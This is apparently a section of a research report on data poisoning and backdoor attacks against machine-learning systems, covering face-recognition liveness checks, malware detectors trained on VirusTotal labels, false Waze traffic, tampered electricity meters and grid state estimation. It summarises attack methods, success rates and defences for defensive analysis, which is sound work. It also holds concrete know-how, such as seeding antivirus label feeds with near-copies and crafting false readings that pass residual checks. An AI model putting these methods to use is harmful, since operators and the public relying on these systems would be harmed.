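Holding a photograph up to a camera is an evasion attack, which the liveness check is meant to stop. An attacker who corrupts the check's training examples can make it accept selected photographs. Le Roux and colleagues added a trigger to 10% of the training images and relabeled them from "spoof" to "live". Tested alone, the two liveness checks they trained on these images accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger. Their equal error rates on ordinary images stayed within about one percentage point of the original checks' rates.

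An auditor who looked at those training images could find both the pattern and the false labels. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tried to avoid leaving either. They added features of one particular fake face to pictures of live people, aiming to make the trained check accept that fake. The changes were slight enough to be hard to see, and the pictures kept the label "live", which was still correct.

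| Image collection and test | Live images replaced | Average error before | Average error after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, unfamiliar type of fake | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| First collection, new poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Second collection, new cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

The top row covers one liveness check, and the other two rows cover another. Iwamatsu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but the average error in the top row rose by half, which a buyer with a reliable earlier figure would notice. Replacing half or more of the live images also takes far more access than adding a few dozen, so the attack would suit someone who controls the whole collection, such as the company that compiled it. The attack also got only one chosen fake face past the check.

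### Finding a backdoor before or after training

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network trained from scratch learned the poisoned identity faster than the honest ones. A company that trains its own network can therefore use their defence, early identity pruning, which removes the ten fastest-learned identities from a collection of thousands during the first part of training. In all five network designs, the attack no longer worked at all after 3,000 batches, and the final accuracy was on a par with that of a normally trained network. The defence also discarded the pictures of nine honest identities.

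Nguyen and colleagues found no such lasting difference in speed when they looked for poisoned windows in traffic data, so the method may not carry over to forecasting. The face recognition researchers did not report testing it against an attacker who knew about it, and an operator who buys a finished network cannot use it. They also advise suppliers to use many identities and cap the number of pictures of each. The cap limits the share of the collection that one false identity can occupy.

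A buyer has to examine the finished network instead. One option is model pairing, which runs two networks side by side and looks for faces on which they disagree. Le Roux and colleagues think it could work against their attack but did not test it. They object that it needs extra computing power and at least one network known to be clean. The method's developers, however, report that it can find backdoors even when both networks are backdoored.

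*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a program that searches for the trigger. The program first calculates a change to an image that would make the network identify everyone as the same person. It then looks through a library of hats, sunglasses and other accessories for the one that most resembles this change. It needs the network and some clean pictures, but no example of the attack.

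The program's first five suggestions included the right type and colour of accessory for 74% of the backdoored networks, compared with 56% for trying every accessory in turn. When the trigger was a combination of two accessories, the figure fell to 20%. The tests used an old closed-set design, so they provide little evidence about the open-set networks in modern gates.

Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. The program flagged 94% of backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. If 1 in 100 delivered networks had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. Raj and colleagues suggest that some false alarms reveal unintended weaknesses, since an accessory can fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A buyer might want to know about those weaknesses too, but could not treat an alarm as evidence of sabotage.

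*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports the best headline result, 100% success for both detection and correction. Its method shows each picture to five general-purpose AI models that can describe images, and treats the picture as poisoned if at least three flag something suspicious. A second program then alters the suspect picture until a classifier gives the correct name again.

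That figure is based on very little data. The researchers sampled 100 pictures from each of three collections, one of which contained objects and animals instead of faces. Only 20 to 34 of the face pictures were poisoned, and a detector that misses one poisoned picture in 30 would still catch all of them between a third and half of the time. The researchers also told the models which kinds of alteration to look for, including make-up and stickers, and one of the two attacks tested used make-up.

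The correction step has a more basic problem, which is that it requires a classifier trained only on clean data, although the paper assumes that the defender has no verified clean data. It also requires the correct name for the picture. The label may supply this during training, but at a gate the system has to determine the name. The voting method looks more useful for screening a supplier's images, with a person reviewing whatever it flags.

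### False enrolments

Le Roux and colleagues' attack needs both a corrupted network and an employee willing to enrol in disguise, but the employee may be enough for other attacks. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on an uncorrupted network by someone with no access to its training data. An insider enrols while wearing a specially designed patch, and other people who wear the same patch then match the insider's template.

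The attack works because the networks distinguish people largely by a small part of the face. If the same patch covers that part in two pictures, the network treats the pictures as similar. The paper calls the attack a backdoor, but the corruption is in the stored template, not in anything the network has learned.

The experiments covered six networks and four collections of faces, with five insiders and 500 pictures of other people for each collection. Every attempt succeeded when the attacker had a copy of the network. When the attacker designed the patch on a different network, between 52% and almost 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the network and the pictures. Without the patch, at most 1.5% of the other people's pictures matched.

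Le Roux and colleagues tested a patch of this kind on their complete system. The clean extractor falsely matched 97.1% of the pairs that reached it, but the liveness check stopped three-quarters of the faces, leaving a survival rate of 23.6%. The survival rate for a backdoored extractor with a small trigger was 19.8%. An attacker who already has a colluding employee would therefore gain little from also corrupting the training images, although the disguise might be less conspicuous.

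A clerk who asks people to uncover their faces would stop most such enrolments. Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed 73 users of face recognition and found that supervision was rare, both at enrolment and afterwards. Some systems let students or staff replace their own photographs through an app. Thirty-five of the users said a system had mistaken them for someone else at least once. People who are used to such errors may not report a false match that somebody caused deliberately.

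### Morphed photographs and swapped names

A morphed photograph blends the faces of two or more people so that each of them matches it. On the two-number map, the employee at (0, 0) and the intruder at (1.2, 0.9) are 1.5 apart, which is beyond the acceptance distance of 1. A blend at (0.6, 0.45) is only 0.75 from each, so it matches both. If an office enrols this picture under the employee's name, the gate will open for either person undisguised.

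Adding more people weakens the effect. With enough dimensions, m people can all be 1.5 apart from one another, and the point equally close to all of them is at a distance of

1.5 × √((m − 1) / (2m))

from each. This is 0.87 for three people and reaches the limit of 1 at nine. Chen, Shen and colleagues cite an attack of this type by Wu and colleagues that dropped to almost no success with ten attackers. The close agreement is partly luck, since the distances in the example are invented, but it illustrates why a morph is a tool for a few accomplices and a wearable trigger could serve any number.

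A liveness check can expose a morph at enrolment only if the office takes the photograph itself. If applicants upload a picture or send in a print, there is no live person to check. At the gate, the accomplice presents a real face and so passes the check. This limits the view of Chen, Shen and colleagues that morphs are easy to detect because a digital picture cannot pass a liveness check.

An attacker can link a face to the wrong name without manipulating an image. For example, someone with a clerk's password could attach their own photograph to a colleague's staff number. Neither a search for triggers nor an accuracy test would find a fault, because the picture is genuine and the network works correctly. If the new photograph replaces the colleague's, the gate will reject the colleague the next time they try to enter, and the fraud will probably be discovered. If the system allows several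 templates per person, it will admit both people, so neither will have a reason to report a problem.

Comparing each new photograph with everyone already enrolled would reveal a person registered under two names. With 10,000 templates, as in the earlier gate example, about 1% of honest applicants would also match a stranger by chance, few enough for staff to review. The search would miss an intruder who had never enrolled under their own name.

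### Which designs are exposed

| Point of corruption | Border gate that reads a passport chip | Watchlist search | Staff-access system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template update | No, because it keeps no template | Only if the operator adds new matches to the list | Yes, if a match alone permits an update |
| Training images | Yes, most plausibly through the liveness check | Yes, but the experiments did not test missed matches | Yes, especially with a colluding employee |
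| Enrolment | Yes, when the passport office accepts a false photograph | Yes, through whoever compiles the list | Yes, especially if staff upload their own photographs |

Border gate users are enrolled at the passport office, perhaps years before the journey. The gate's operator can therefore protect its own network perfectly and still admit two people on one morphed photograph. A worn trigger is less of a threat, because a passport office should refuse a photograph in which something covers part of the face. A backdoor in the liveness check does not depend on the passport photograph in this way, because it is meant to let a fake through. Neither Le Roux and colleagues nor Iwamatsu and colleagues tested such a backdoor against a passport photograph, and an officer watching the gates might well see the fake.

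A wanted person on a watchlist hopes not to match, whereas all the attacks described here try to create a false match. Le Roux and colleagues explicitly left out attacks meant to avoid recognition. Their results show that a network can learn a hidden response to a trigger, which makes a trigger for missed matches plausible, but they do not show how well one would work. A wrong name on the list would instead lead staff to stop an innocent person.

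Le Roux and colleagues tried to create a trigger that matches many people's ordinary templates, so that an attacker would need no colluding employee. It matched at most 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from badly trained networks, so they concluded that the risk was not high. But they measured success against one template at a time, whereas a station gate that searches everyone enrolled compares each passenger with many templates. If a trigger had a 1% chance of matching each template and the chances were independent, it would match at least one of 100 templates 63% of the time. A gate that first requires a ticket or card makes only one comparison, so the chance stays at 1%.

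## Demonstrations on working services, red-team exercises and incidents

The experiments on load histories, triggers and faces measured how much damage false data do once they are in a training set. Most assumed that an attacker could put the data there. There are four kinds of evidence on whether anyone can do that to a working service, or has done it.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Cases | Did a model learn from the false data? |
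|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on public data | The damage, if an attacker has the assumed access | Corrupted load histories, hidden triggers in forecasters, electricity thieves labelled honest | Yes |
| Laboratory test with real products or people | That the method survives contact with real equipment | Labels from 13 installed antivirus products, face triggers worn by volunteers | Yes |
| Test on a working service | That false data get past the operator's actual checks | Harmless apps that VirusTotal labelled malicious, false traffic jams on Waze | Not shown |
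| Confirmed incident | That someone had the means and a motive | False "not spam" reports to Gmail, mutated ransomware files on VirusTotal, altered electricity meters in Puerto Rico, 99 phones in a Berlin handcart | Not shown |

No case in the table shows both that false data entered a working service and that a model there learned from them. In the third row's case, the researchers had only ordinary users' access and could see only what the service displayed. Testers authorised by the operator could trace the false records into training and measure their effect on the retrained model.

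### Labels from antivirus services

The closest demonstrations of a compromised label feed come from malware detection. Developers of machine-learning detectors need many thousands of files labelled harmless or malicious, far more than analysts can examine, so many developers take their labels from VirusTotal. This website runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines, and the developers count a file as malicious if enough engines flag it. Anyone can submit a file, so an attacker can influence the labels without breaking into any system.

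Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, altered harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines would mistake them for known malware. They submitted 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and at least one engine flagged each of them. On average, 13 of the 62 engines flagged an app, which is enough for many developers to label it malicious. No engine flagged any of the more than 20,000 apps that the researchers repackaged and submitted without the misleading addition.

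The researchers marked their 160 files as research samples and later had VirusTotal delete them, to avoid contaminating other people's training data. They simulated the rest of the attack on their own computers with about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious. The table shows how much malware five detectors caught when the researchers allowed each to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps.

| Detector | No false labels | 1% of training set falsely labelled | 10% falsely labelled |
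|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92% | 91% | 75% |
| Boosted decision trees | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| Neural network | 90% | 88% | 57% |
| Random forest on sequences of program calls | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Random forest on the network of program calls | 88% | 89% | 86% |

With 1% false labels and a much stricter limit of one false alarm per 1,000 harmless apps, the neural network's detection rate fell from 55% to 43%. The other four detectors lost between one and four percentage points. Lan and colleagues describe 1% false labels as enough to deny service, but that description fits only the neural network at this stricter limit.

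Making the detectors flag one particular app took far fewer files. The researchers added five near-copies of a popular harmless app, all labelled malicious, which made up 0.015% of the training set. At the 1% setting, four of the five detectors then flagged the genuine app in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. At the stricter setting, two of the five never flagged it. The detectors still caught roughly as much real malware as before, so an overall accuracy test would not have exposed the attack.

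The researchers also tried a defence that compares each file's label with the labels of the most similar files. Paudice and colleagues had used this approach successfully in 2018, but here it had almost no effect at the 1% setting because the near-copies were one another's closest neighbours and all carried the same false label.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) extended the attack to Windows programs and to false labels in both directions. The attacker submits files and reads the labels returned, but knows nothing about the detectors that other people will train. The researchers installed 13 antivirus products and counted a file as harmless only if all 13 cleared it. They then trained eight detectors on the resulting labels, with altered copies of 60 target programs (30 malware and 30 harmless) mixed in. The table shows how often the detectors misjudged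 the unaltered targets.

| False files per target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Misjudged, labels from one antivirus product | Misjudged, labels from 13 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 65% | 56% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 91% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 98% | 92% |

The paper's headline figure of 0.06% is the share of false files per target, so the 92% result required 3.7% of the training data. But when the researchers attacked one program at a time, 100 false files were enough to mislead all eight detectors for both programs they tried. The detectors' average score on other files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Under the 13-product labels, between 82% and 87% of the attacks still worked against six existing defences.

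Yang and colleagues then tested on the live VirusTotal service whether they could make harmless programs look malicious and malware look harmless, using 30 files for each. The altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the threshold of about ten that developers commonly use to label a file malicious. The altered malware fell from 52 detections to 29, so it would still have been labelled malicious, although disguising malware had worked in the laboratory.

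Both teams assume that somebody later collects the false files and trains on them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might remove duplicates, check where files came from or rescan them later, but they tested none of these steps. Nobody has shown that either attack makes a commercial detector worse.

### From file labels to meter readings and identities

Power companies and station operators also accept labels that an outside party produces by a fixed procedure. A forecaster who trains on settlement metering trusts the metering company much as a malware researcher trusts VirusTotal. The attacks on antivirus labels depend on two further conditions, which hold to varying degrees in energy and transport.

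The antivirus engines look for fragments of known malware, while the downstream detectors use features of the whole file, so a small change can reverse the label and leave the features almost the same. A morphed photograph exploits a similar difference between the clerk's check and the network's comparison in face recognition enrolment. This method is harder to use on meter readings because the label is a measurement that nobody has to interpret, so an attacker has to tamper with the meter or falsify the record.

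Attacks that rely on open submission are harder to carry over to load forecasting. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh) points out that an attacker cannot add invented records to a utility's data, because every meter has to be physically registered and cannot supply extra readings for a given period. Adding 100 near-copies of one file has no direct equivalent in a load archive, where the attacker must overwrite real hourly readings. Collections of face images are more open, especially if the supplier gathers pictures from the internet or lets people upload their own.

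Combining labels from 13 antivirus products instead of using one reduced the attack's success only from 98% to 92%. All 13 products examined the same file, which the attacker had made and could test against each of them in advance. Two meters on the same line each take their own measurement, so an attacker would have to falsify both. A second record is therefore a better safeguard than 13 judgements of one false record, provided that a different organisation really holds it.

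### False labels in recorded incidents

The best-documented real-world case of an attack on a label feed involves email. When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", that report can become a label for training the spam filter. Bursztein (2018), then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google counted at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

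The attackers needed only email accounts and altered only labels. Google noticed the attempts, but Bursztein does not say whether any of them made the filter worse. The 2018 filter is out of date, but the incident shows that organised groups will attack a label feed when they stand to gain from it. It also illustrates a bias in all incident records, since they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

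An entry in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an incident on VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used a program to turn one ransomware file into many mutated variants. Some variants no longer ran, yet the service still classed them as the same ransomware family. AVID files the case under poisoning during data preparation. The false samples were available for developers to collect, but it is unknown whether any detector learned from them or whether that was the purpose.

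Neither incident involved a forecast or a biometric system. They are better evidence about motive than about how vulnerable load forecasters are. Spammers profit directly from a weaker filter, while few people would profit as directly from a wrong load forecast, although a trader who knew that tomorrow's forecast would be too low might.

### False traffic on live maps

Navigation services estimate traffic from the positions and speeds that drivers' phones report. In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether software posing as phones could create false traffic jams on Waze, a navigation app owned by Google. They chose roads in thinly populated areas, worked mostly between 3 and 5 a.m. and stopped when a real Waze user came near, which happened twice.

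The researchers created false jams in Waze on every type of road they tried, in six American states and in British Columbia. Waze then rerouted their own test user. With no other traffic, a false jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes. Once the reported speeds returned to normal, Waze cleared it within two to five minutes. The false jams did not spread to Google Maps, but false reports of accidents and roadworks did.

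The researchers reported their findings to Google, and Fortune (2016) reported that the company had fixed some of the flaws but not all. Wang and colleagues later wrote that their work had led to significant improvements. The tests are now about a decade old, so they do not show how the service would respond today.

People without technical skill have also tried this. *Waze Data Poisoning* (Schneier on Security, 2016) quotes an account of residents who falsely reported blocked roads to keep through traffic out of their neighbourhoods, sometimes with several people reporting the same blockage. Waze replied that nobody could fool it for long, because the next drivers would report that the road was clear and the system could detect whether a phone was moving.

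In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert sent a handcart carrying 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed the streets as congested. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams on Google* (2020), the map showed normal traffic again whenever a car drove past at ordinary speed. The description of the method comes from Weckert himself, but Google did not dispute it.

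In all these cases the false data changed a live input, which is false data injection. None of the sources shows that a model was retrained on the false data. Waze recovered quickly, as one would expect if it was simply averaging current speeds, but this does not show whether the false speeds were also archived for later training.

A single false jam in a traffic service's historical records would probably have little effect on its forecasts. Suppose the service estimates the usual speed for each half-hour of the week by averaging a year of records, with each week weighted equally. One false half-hour at 10 mph on a road that normally runs at 60 mph would lower the estimate by 50/52, or about 1 mph. An attacker who repeated it every week for a year would lower the estimate to 10 mph, and the service would always predict congestion at that time. The attacker would need a road with few real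 drivers, because their correct readings would offset the false ones.

The backdoor studies on California's road sensors, published from 2024 to 2026, retrained their models on false traffic data, but they used archived readings and did not test a working service.

### Altered meters in Puerto Rico

Meter fraud is the clearest field case of corrupted demand records. Krebs on Security (2012) published details of an FBI bulletin about smart meters in Puerto Rico. A spot check by the utility found that about 10% of the meters had been tampered with. An altered meter typically cut the customer's bill by 50% to 75% but kept reporting, so it appeared to work normally. The FBI estimated that the utility's losses could reach $400 million a year.

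If the spot check was representative and the cheats were typical customers, customers' combined readings were 5% to 7.5% too low. A company that forecast demand from these readings would underestimate it, and its usual accuracy scores would not reveal the error. An operator that measures load at power stations and on transmission lines would still record the true total, so the fraud would corrupt forecasts for individual districts or groups of customers more than the forecast for the whole system.

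The customers wanted lower bills and presumably did not consider the effect on forecasting models. Krebs on Security does not report that a model was trained on the false readings. The case shows that false demand records can accumulate on a large scale for reasons unrelated to sabotage.

### How undetected theft corrupts theft detectors

Utilities also train models to detect electricity theft, but their records falsely label thieves who haven't been caught as honest customers. A detector trained on those records learns to classify these thieves' consumption patterns as honest and becomes more likely to miss similar theft.

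Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues simulated this process in *Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids*, using half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months. They created the thefts with six formulas, such as reporting a fixed fraction of true consumption or reporting nothing for part of the day. They then labelled some of the thefts honest and measured how well various detectors classified single days of consumption. Each cell in the table gives the share of thefts detected, followed by the share of honest days wrongly flagged.

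| Detector shared by all customers | No false labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (the weakest) | 82% / 18% | 78% / 20% | 73% / 26% | 67% / 33% |
| Autoencoder (the best single model) | 94% / 5% | 90% / 9% | 86% / 14% | 81% / 18% |
| Three networks in sequence | 95% / 3% | 94% / 4% | 93% / 5% | 92% / 6% |

The autoencoder learns to reproduce honest daily records and flags any day it reproduces badly. If thieves' records are among its training examples, it learns to reproduce those as well. Across the seven standard detectors, the detection rate fell by an average of about 4 percentage points with 10% false labels, 9 with 20% and 15 with 30%. The rate for the proposed design, which passes each record through three networks in turn, fell by only 1 to 3 points.

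The loss is larger than it looks when theft is uncommon. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 daily records are thefts, as in Puerto Rico. With correct labels, the autoencoder would catch 94 thefts and wrongly flag about 47 honest records, so two-thirds of its alarms would be right. With 20% false labels, it would catch 86 thefts and wrongly flag about 122 honest records, so only about 40% of its alarms would be right. An inspector would notice the extra wasted visits before the missed thefts.

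The higher levels of false labelling are probably unrealistic if undetected theft is the only cause. Takiddin and colleagues chose these levels because existing detectors miss 6% to 20% of thefts. But if a tenth of customers steal and the detector misses a fifth of them, only 2% of customers have a false label. Reaching 20% would take far more theft, much worse detection or someone changing the labels on purpose.

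The study also tested a separate detector for each customer, with up to 30% of that customer's records falsely labelled. These detectors lost slightly more accuracy than the shared ones. A meter altered on the day of installation would be a harder case, because the detector would have no genuine records from that customer to learn from. The Irish study dates from 2021 and used the same six formulas to simulate every theft, so the near-immunity of its best design may not extend to newer kinds of fraud.

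### Teaching an alarm to tolerate false readings

An attacker could also corrupt the records to prepare for a later fraud. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a detector that monitors a neighbourhood of 200 homes using the ratio of the harmonic mean of all the meter readings to their ordinary mean. If two homes each use 2 kW, both means are 2 and the ratio is 1. If one home falsely reports 1 kW, the harmonic mean is 1.33, the ordinary mean is 1.5, and the ratio drops to 0.89. The ratio stays the same when a cold evening doubles every home's consumption.

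The detector learns from past data how far the ratio normally strays and raises an alarm when it strays further. False readings in the training data make large deviations look normal, so the detector sets wider limits and a later fraud can stay inside them.

The paper compares two attackers. One has entered the utility's servers and can alter the calculated deviations directly. The other, which the researchers consider more plausible, has compromised some of the meters and knows nothing about the detector. The most robust of the training methods they compared used a loss function that grows very slowly for large deviations. This limits the influence of extreme readings, as the robust fits on load histories did.

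### A gap in grid research, and missing tests

In *Data Poisoning* (2024), Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed attacks on machine learning in power grids and concluded that researchers had neglected poisoning in favour of evasion. They attributed this to an assumption that training is secure, which would leave evasion as the only attack worth studying. They also found that fewer of the poisoning papers than the evasion papers offered a defence.

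The review discusses nine studies of evasion and eight of poisoning but does not count the literature as a whole, so the size of the gap depends on the reviewers' judgement. Their explanation is still persuasive, because the assumption fits a model that one company trains on its own servers but not one that learns from thousands of household meters or shares its training among many participants. Since 2024, GridTroj and the study of Australian households by Sievers and colleagues have begun to fill the gap, though only in simulation.

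Agah and colleagues, at the University of Texas and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, planned to red-team current methods for optimising the grid as their next step. In a red-team exercise, an organisation authorises people to attack its own systems so that it can find the weaknesses before real attackers do. Testing a working utility's training pipeline would go further and show what no simulation can, such as whether the people who maintain the archive would notice a week of false readings.

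The table of cases includes no authorised test of a forecasting or biometric training pipeline at a utility, laboratory, airport or border agency. The table is not based on a systematic survey of such tests or of incident databases, and these organisations have good reasons to keep their results confidential. The absence of such tests from the table is therefore not evidence that nobody has run one, or that an operator's pipeline would pass one.

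### What access costs

Attacks that use a public channel have become easier to carry out. Weckert needed 99 phones, each with its own SIM card, and someone to pull the cart. Wang and colleagues replaced the phones with software. Submitting many false reports requires many accounts, and Bursztein described black markets that routinely sold them in 2018. Attackers also need less knowledge to target malware detectors. The 2025 attack exploited a known blind spot in its target detectors, while the 2026 attack required no information about its targets and its experiments ran on one desktop computer.

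Meter fraud costs more per record because someone has to alter each meter, but the proceeds cover that cost. The FBI expected, with medium confidence, that it would spread for this reason.

The public cannot submit data to a grid operator's load archive, so an attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or a break-in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders switched off the power, as a precedent for gaining full control of a utility's systems. An attacker with that much control has little need to poison training data and wait for the next retraining. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who can reach only the archive or a supplier's data feed, or who wants to profit quietly from wrong forecasts.

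If AI tools make break-ins easier, they will raise the risk most for these closed archives, where breaking in takes most of the effort. They will make little difference to Waze or VirusTotal, which accept data from anyone. An intruder would still have to learn which records the operator trains on, when it next retrains and who compares the archive with other measurements, much of which is specific to that company's routines.

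## Telling an attack from a benign fault

A benign fault is a data or model error without hostile intent, and it can leave the same numbers in the training archive as an attack. If a day-ahead load forecast has run 3% low for a month, someone may have falsified the archive, but a contractor may instead have entered the wrong scaling for a new meter, or a factory may have opened nearby.

According to *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026), a natural disturbance usually calls for an electrical or operational response, while a cyberattack also calls for a security response. An operator that repairs falsified data as if a sensor had failed leaves the intruder's access in place. Engineers may also tend to assume a benign cause. Sanandaji, Poolla and colleagues pointed out in *An Abrupt Change Detection Heuristic with Applications to Cyber Data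 Attacks* (2014) that people had traditionally attributed sudden changes in grid data to ageing meters, malfunctions or storms, when some might be attacks.

### Innocent causes that look like poisoning

| Innocent cause | Effect on the records | Attack it resembles | Sign that favours the innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | The same value repeats | False readings on one channel | No variation at all while neighbouring sensors move |
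| Miscalibrated sensor | Every reading is off by the same percentage | A small, steady bias | The error dates from an installation or repair |
| Clock error | Readings land in the wrong hour | Altered peaks | The error changes sign as load rises and falls |
| Unit error | Values are off by a fixed factor | Gross corruption | The factor is a round number, such as 1,000 |
| Missing readings stored as zeros | Load appears to vanish for some hours | Lowered labels | The gaps match communication failures |
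| Faulty software update | Many channels go wrong together | A coordinated attack | The errors begin with the release |
| Concept drift | Readings are true but old patterns no longer hold | Gradual poisoning | Independent meters agree with the readings |
| Ageing face, new beard or glasses | One person's match scores fall | Template poisoning | Staff can see the change |
| New, dirty or moved camera | Everyone's scores fall at one gate | A corrupted recognition network | The same people match normally at other gates |

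A channel here means one series of readings, such as those from a single meter or road sensor.

Some benign faults leave a recognisable pattern in the data. Suppose a clock stamps every reading an hour late, and load rises by 2,000 MW between 7 and 8 a.m. and falls by 2,000 MW between 10 and 11 p.m. The archive will be 2,000 MW too low at 8 a.m. and 2,000 MW too high at 11 p.m., while the daily total looks normal. An attacker would have little reason to produce that pattern.

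Zeros are harder to attribute to a fault or an attack. If a database stores zero for a random 3% of the hours in a year, a least-squares forecast falls by about 3%, whether a broken modem or an intruder caused the zeros.

The weather records that many forecasting researchers use mark some missing observations with special code numbers, which a model would treat as extreme weather. Obioma and colleagues excluded any history or label that contained a value far beyond its channel's usual range, which removed 0.065% of the weather examples and none from the road or electricity data. This check worked because the codes were absurd as measurements. A range check would not have caught ERCOT's erroneous market inputs, some of which went unnoticed for more than six months, because they were plausible numbers.

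Some faults in solar arrays trigger no alarm. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, explain that a short circuit between two lines of an array may not blow the fuse in weak sunlight, because the current is too small. The array then produces less power than it should, and a forecasting model trained on its output learns the reduced output as normal.

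### What each kind of evidence can separate

False labels affect a model only when it is retrained, so timing helps to locate the problem. If forecasts worsen on the day of a retraining while the live readings look normal, the training data or the new software is the more likely source. The date alone is not enough to establish intent, since an intruder can act on the day of a software release.

A forecast error can also fade while its cause continues. In *Characterizing Prediction Model Responses to Attack Inputs*, Madabhushi and Dewri tested five neural networks that predicted the combined demand of 114 apartments from the previous hour's readings. In one example, they added 650 kW to the demand between 3 and 5 a.m. The predictions fluctuated for about an hour and then settled at a steady distance from the readings. An alarm that looks for changes in the error would sound at the start of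 such an attack and then stop. The networks are now dated, but any forecaster that reads recent load can adapt in this way.

The scenario also shows a limit of independent metering. The simulated attacker switched on real appliances, so every meter would have recorded the same extra demand. A second meter can reveal a false reading, but not whether a real surge in demand came from an attack or a cold night.

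Faults tend to affect readings that pass through the same equipment. If all the bad readings come through one communications gateway, the gateway is probably the source, although someone may have broken into it. Errors that fall only on the hours that matter most look more suspicious. A random fault would almost never produce the 70 false hours in the earlier example, which all fell on the year's coldest evenings. But a meter that misreads above a certain load would produce errors in exactly those hours, so an engineer has to test the meter before deciding whether the errors came from an attack.

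Who gains from the errors can also help distinguish an attack from a fault. If miscalibration is as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the chance that 20 faulty meters all read low is about one in a million. In Puerto Rico, the altered meters cut customers' bills, which is hard to explain as an accident. A design flaw in one meter model could also make every unit read low, so investigators should check whether the errors correlate with the model or with the customers who benefit.

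Access logs come closest to evidence of intent. They can show that an account changed July's readings in October, and a work order can show whether the change was a legitimate correction. But the log identifies an account, not a person, and an intruder with enough control can delete entries. Statistics can show that data are abnormal, but showing that somebody meant to corrupt them usually takes evidence from outside the data, such as a stolen password, an opened meter case or a trade that profited from the error.

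### Following one value from the device to the database

Ahsan and colleagues combined measurements with computer records for software that manages solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. They compared each value as it appeared in the device's own reading, the network packet that carried it and the log of the program that received it. They then followed the value through the program's calculations to the command the program sent back.

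| True cause | Device reading, packet and log | Later calculations | Conclusion reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| System fault | All agree, far outside the normal range | As expected | System fault |
| False data injection | Packet and log 24% above the device reading | As expected | False data injection |
| Corruption of the program's memory | All agree, normal | One value changes unexpectedly | Memory corruption |
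| Corruption of the program's memory | All agree, moderately unusual | One value changes unexpectedly | Memory corruption |
| System fault, with a slightly altered packet | Packet and log 4% below the device reading | As expected | False data injection |

The researchers designed the last case to make their method fail. A real fault had occurred, but an attacker altered the packet, which drew attention away from the fault. The method correctly detected the tampering but misidentified the cause of the failure, so an investigator should not stop after finding one explanation.

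Five constructed cases show how the reasoning works but cannot be used to estimate an error rate. The method also relies on the device not having been tampered with. A meter altered like those in Puerto Rico would send the same false number to all three places, so the comparison would suggest a fault or, if the number looked ordinary, show no problem.

### When false readings obey the laws of physics

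Control rooms measure more quantities than they need to describe the grid, so the readings can check one another. If 100 MW flows into a junction and the meters on the two outgoing lines show 50 MW and 40 MW, at least one meter is wrong. State estimation applies this idea to the whole network. A program finds the voltages that best fit all the readings and calculates the remaining misfit:

J = Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / σᵢ²

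Here zᵢ is a reading, ẑᵢ is the value that the fitted voltages imply, and σᵢ is the meter's normal error. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated a 14-node network with 72 readings and 27 unknowns. With ordinary meter noise, J should average 72 − 27 = 45 and lie between 28 and 65 about 95% of the time.

Failed or miscalibrated sensors and clumsy attacks both produce readings that contradict neighbouring ones, which raises J, the measure of how poorly the readings fit the estimated state of the grid. But if an attacker changes all the affected readings so that they describe another possible state, J stays the same. In the simulation, such an attack shifted one estimated voltage angle by 4°, yet J averaged 43.6 both with and without it. The attacker needed nearly complete knowledge of the network. An attacker with partial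 knowledge was easier to detect than one who crudely changed the reading for a single line, because the larger set of changes was inconsistent.

Some fabricated readings fit the physical model more closely than real ones do. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studied attacks in which a neural network learns from old readings and generates replacements. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average reading for each situation, which lacks the random noise of real meters. J, which measures the mismatch between the readings and the model, therefore falls below its normal range. In tests on three such attacks, an alarm for values of J that were either too high or too low had a detection rate of up to 99%. The usual alarm, which responds only to high values, detected at most 5% with a similar rate of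 false alarms.

This helps an investigator tell an attack from a fault, since broken sensors usually raise J. But overly smooth readings don't prove an attack, because a utility that fills gaps in its data with a model's estimates would probably produce them too. The researchers also left out attackers who know about the test.

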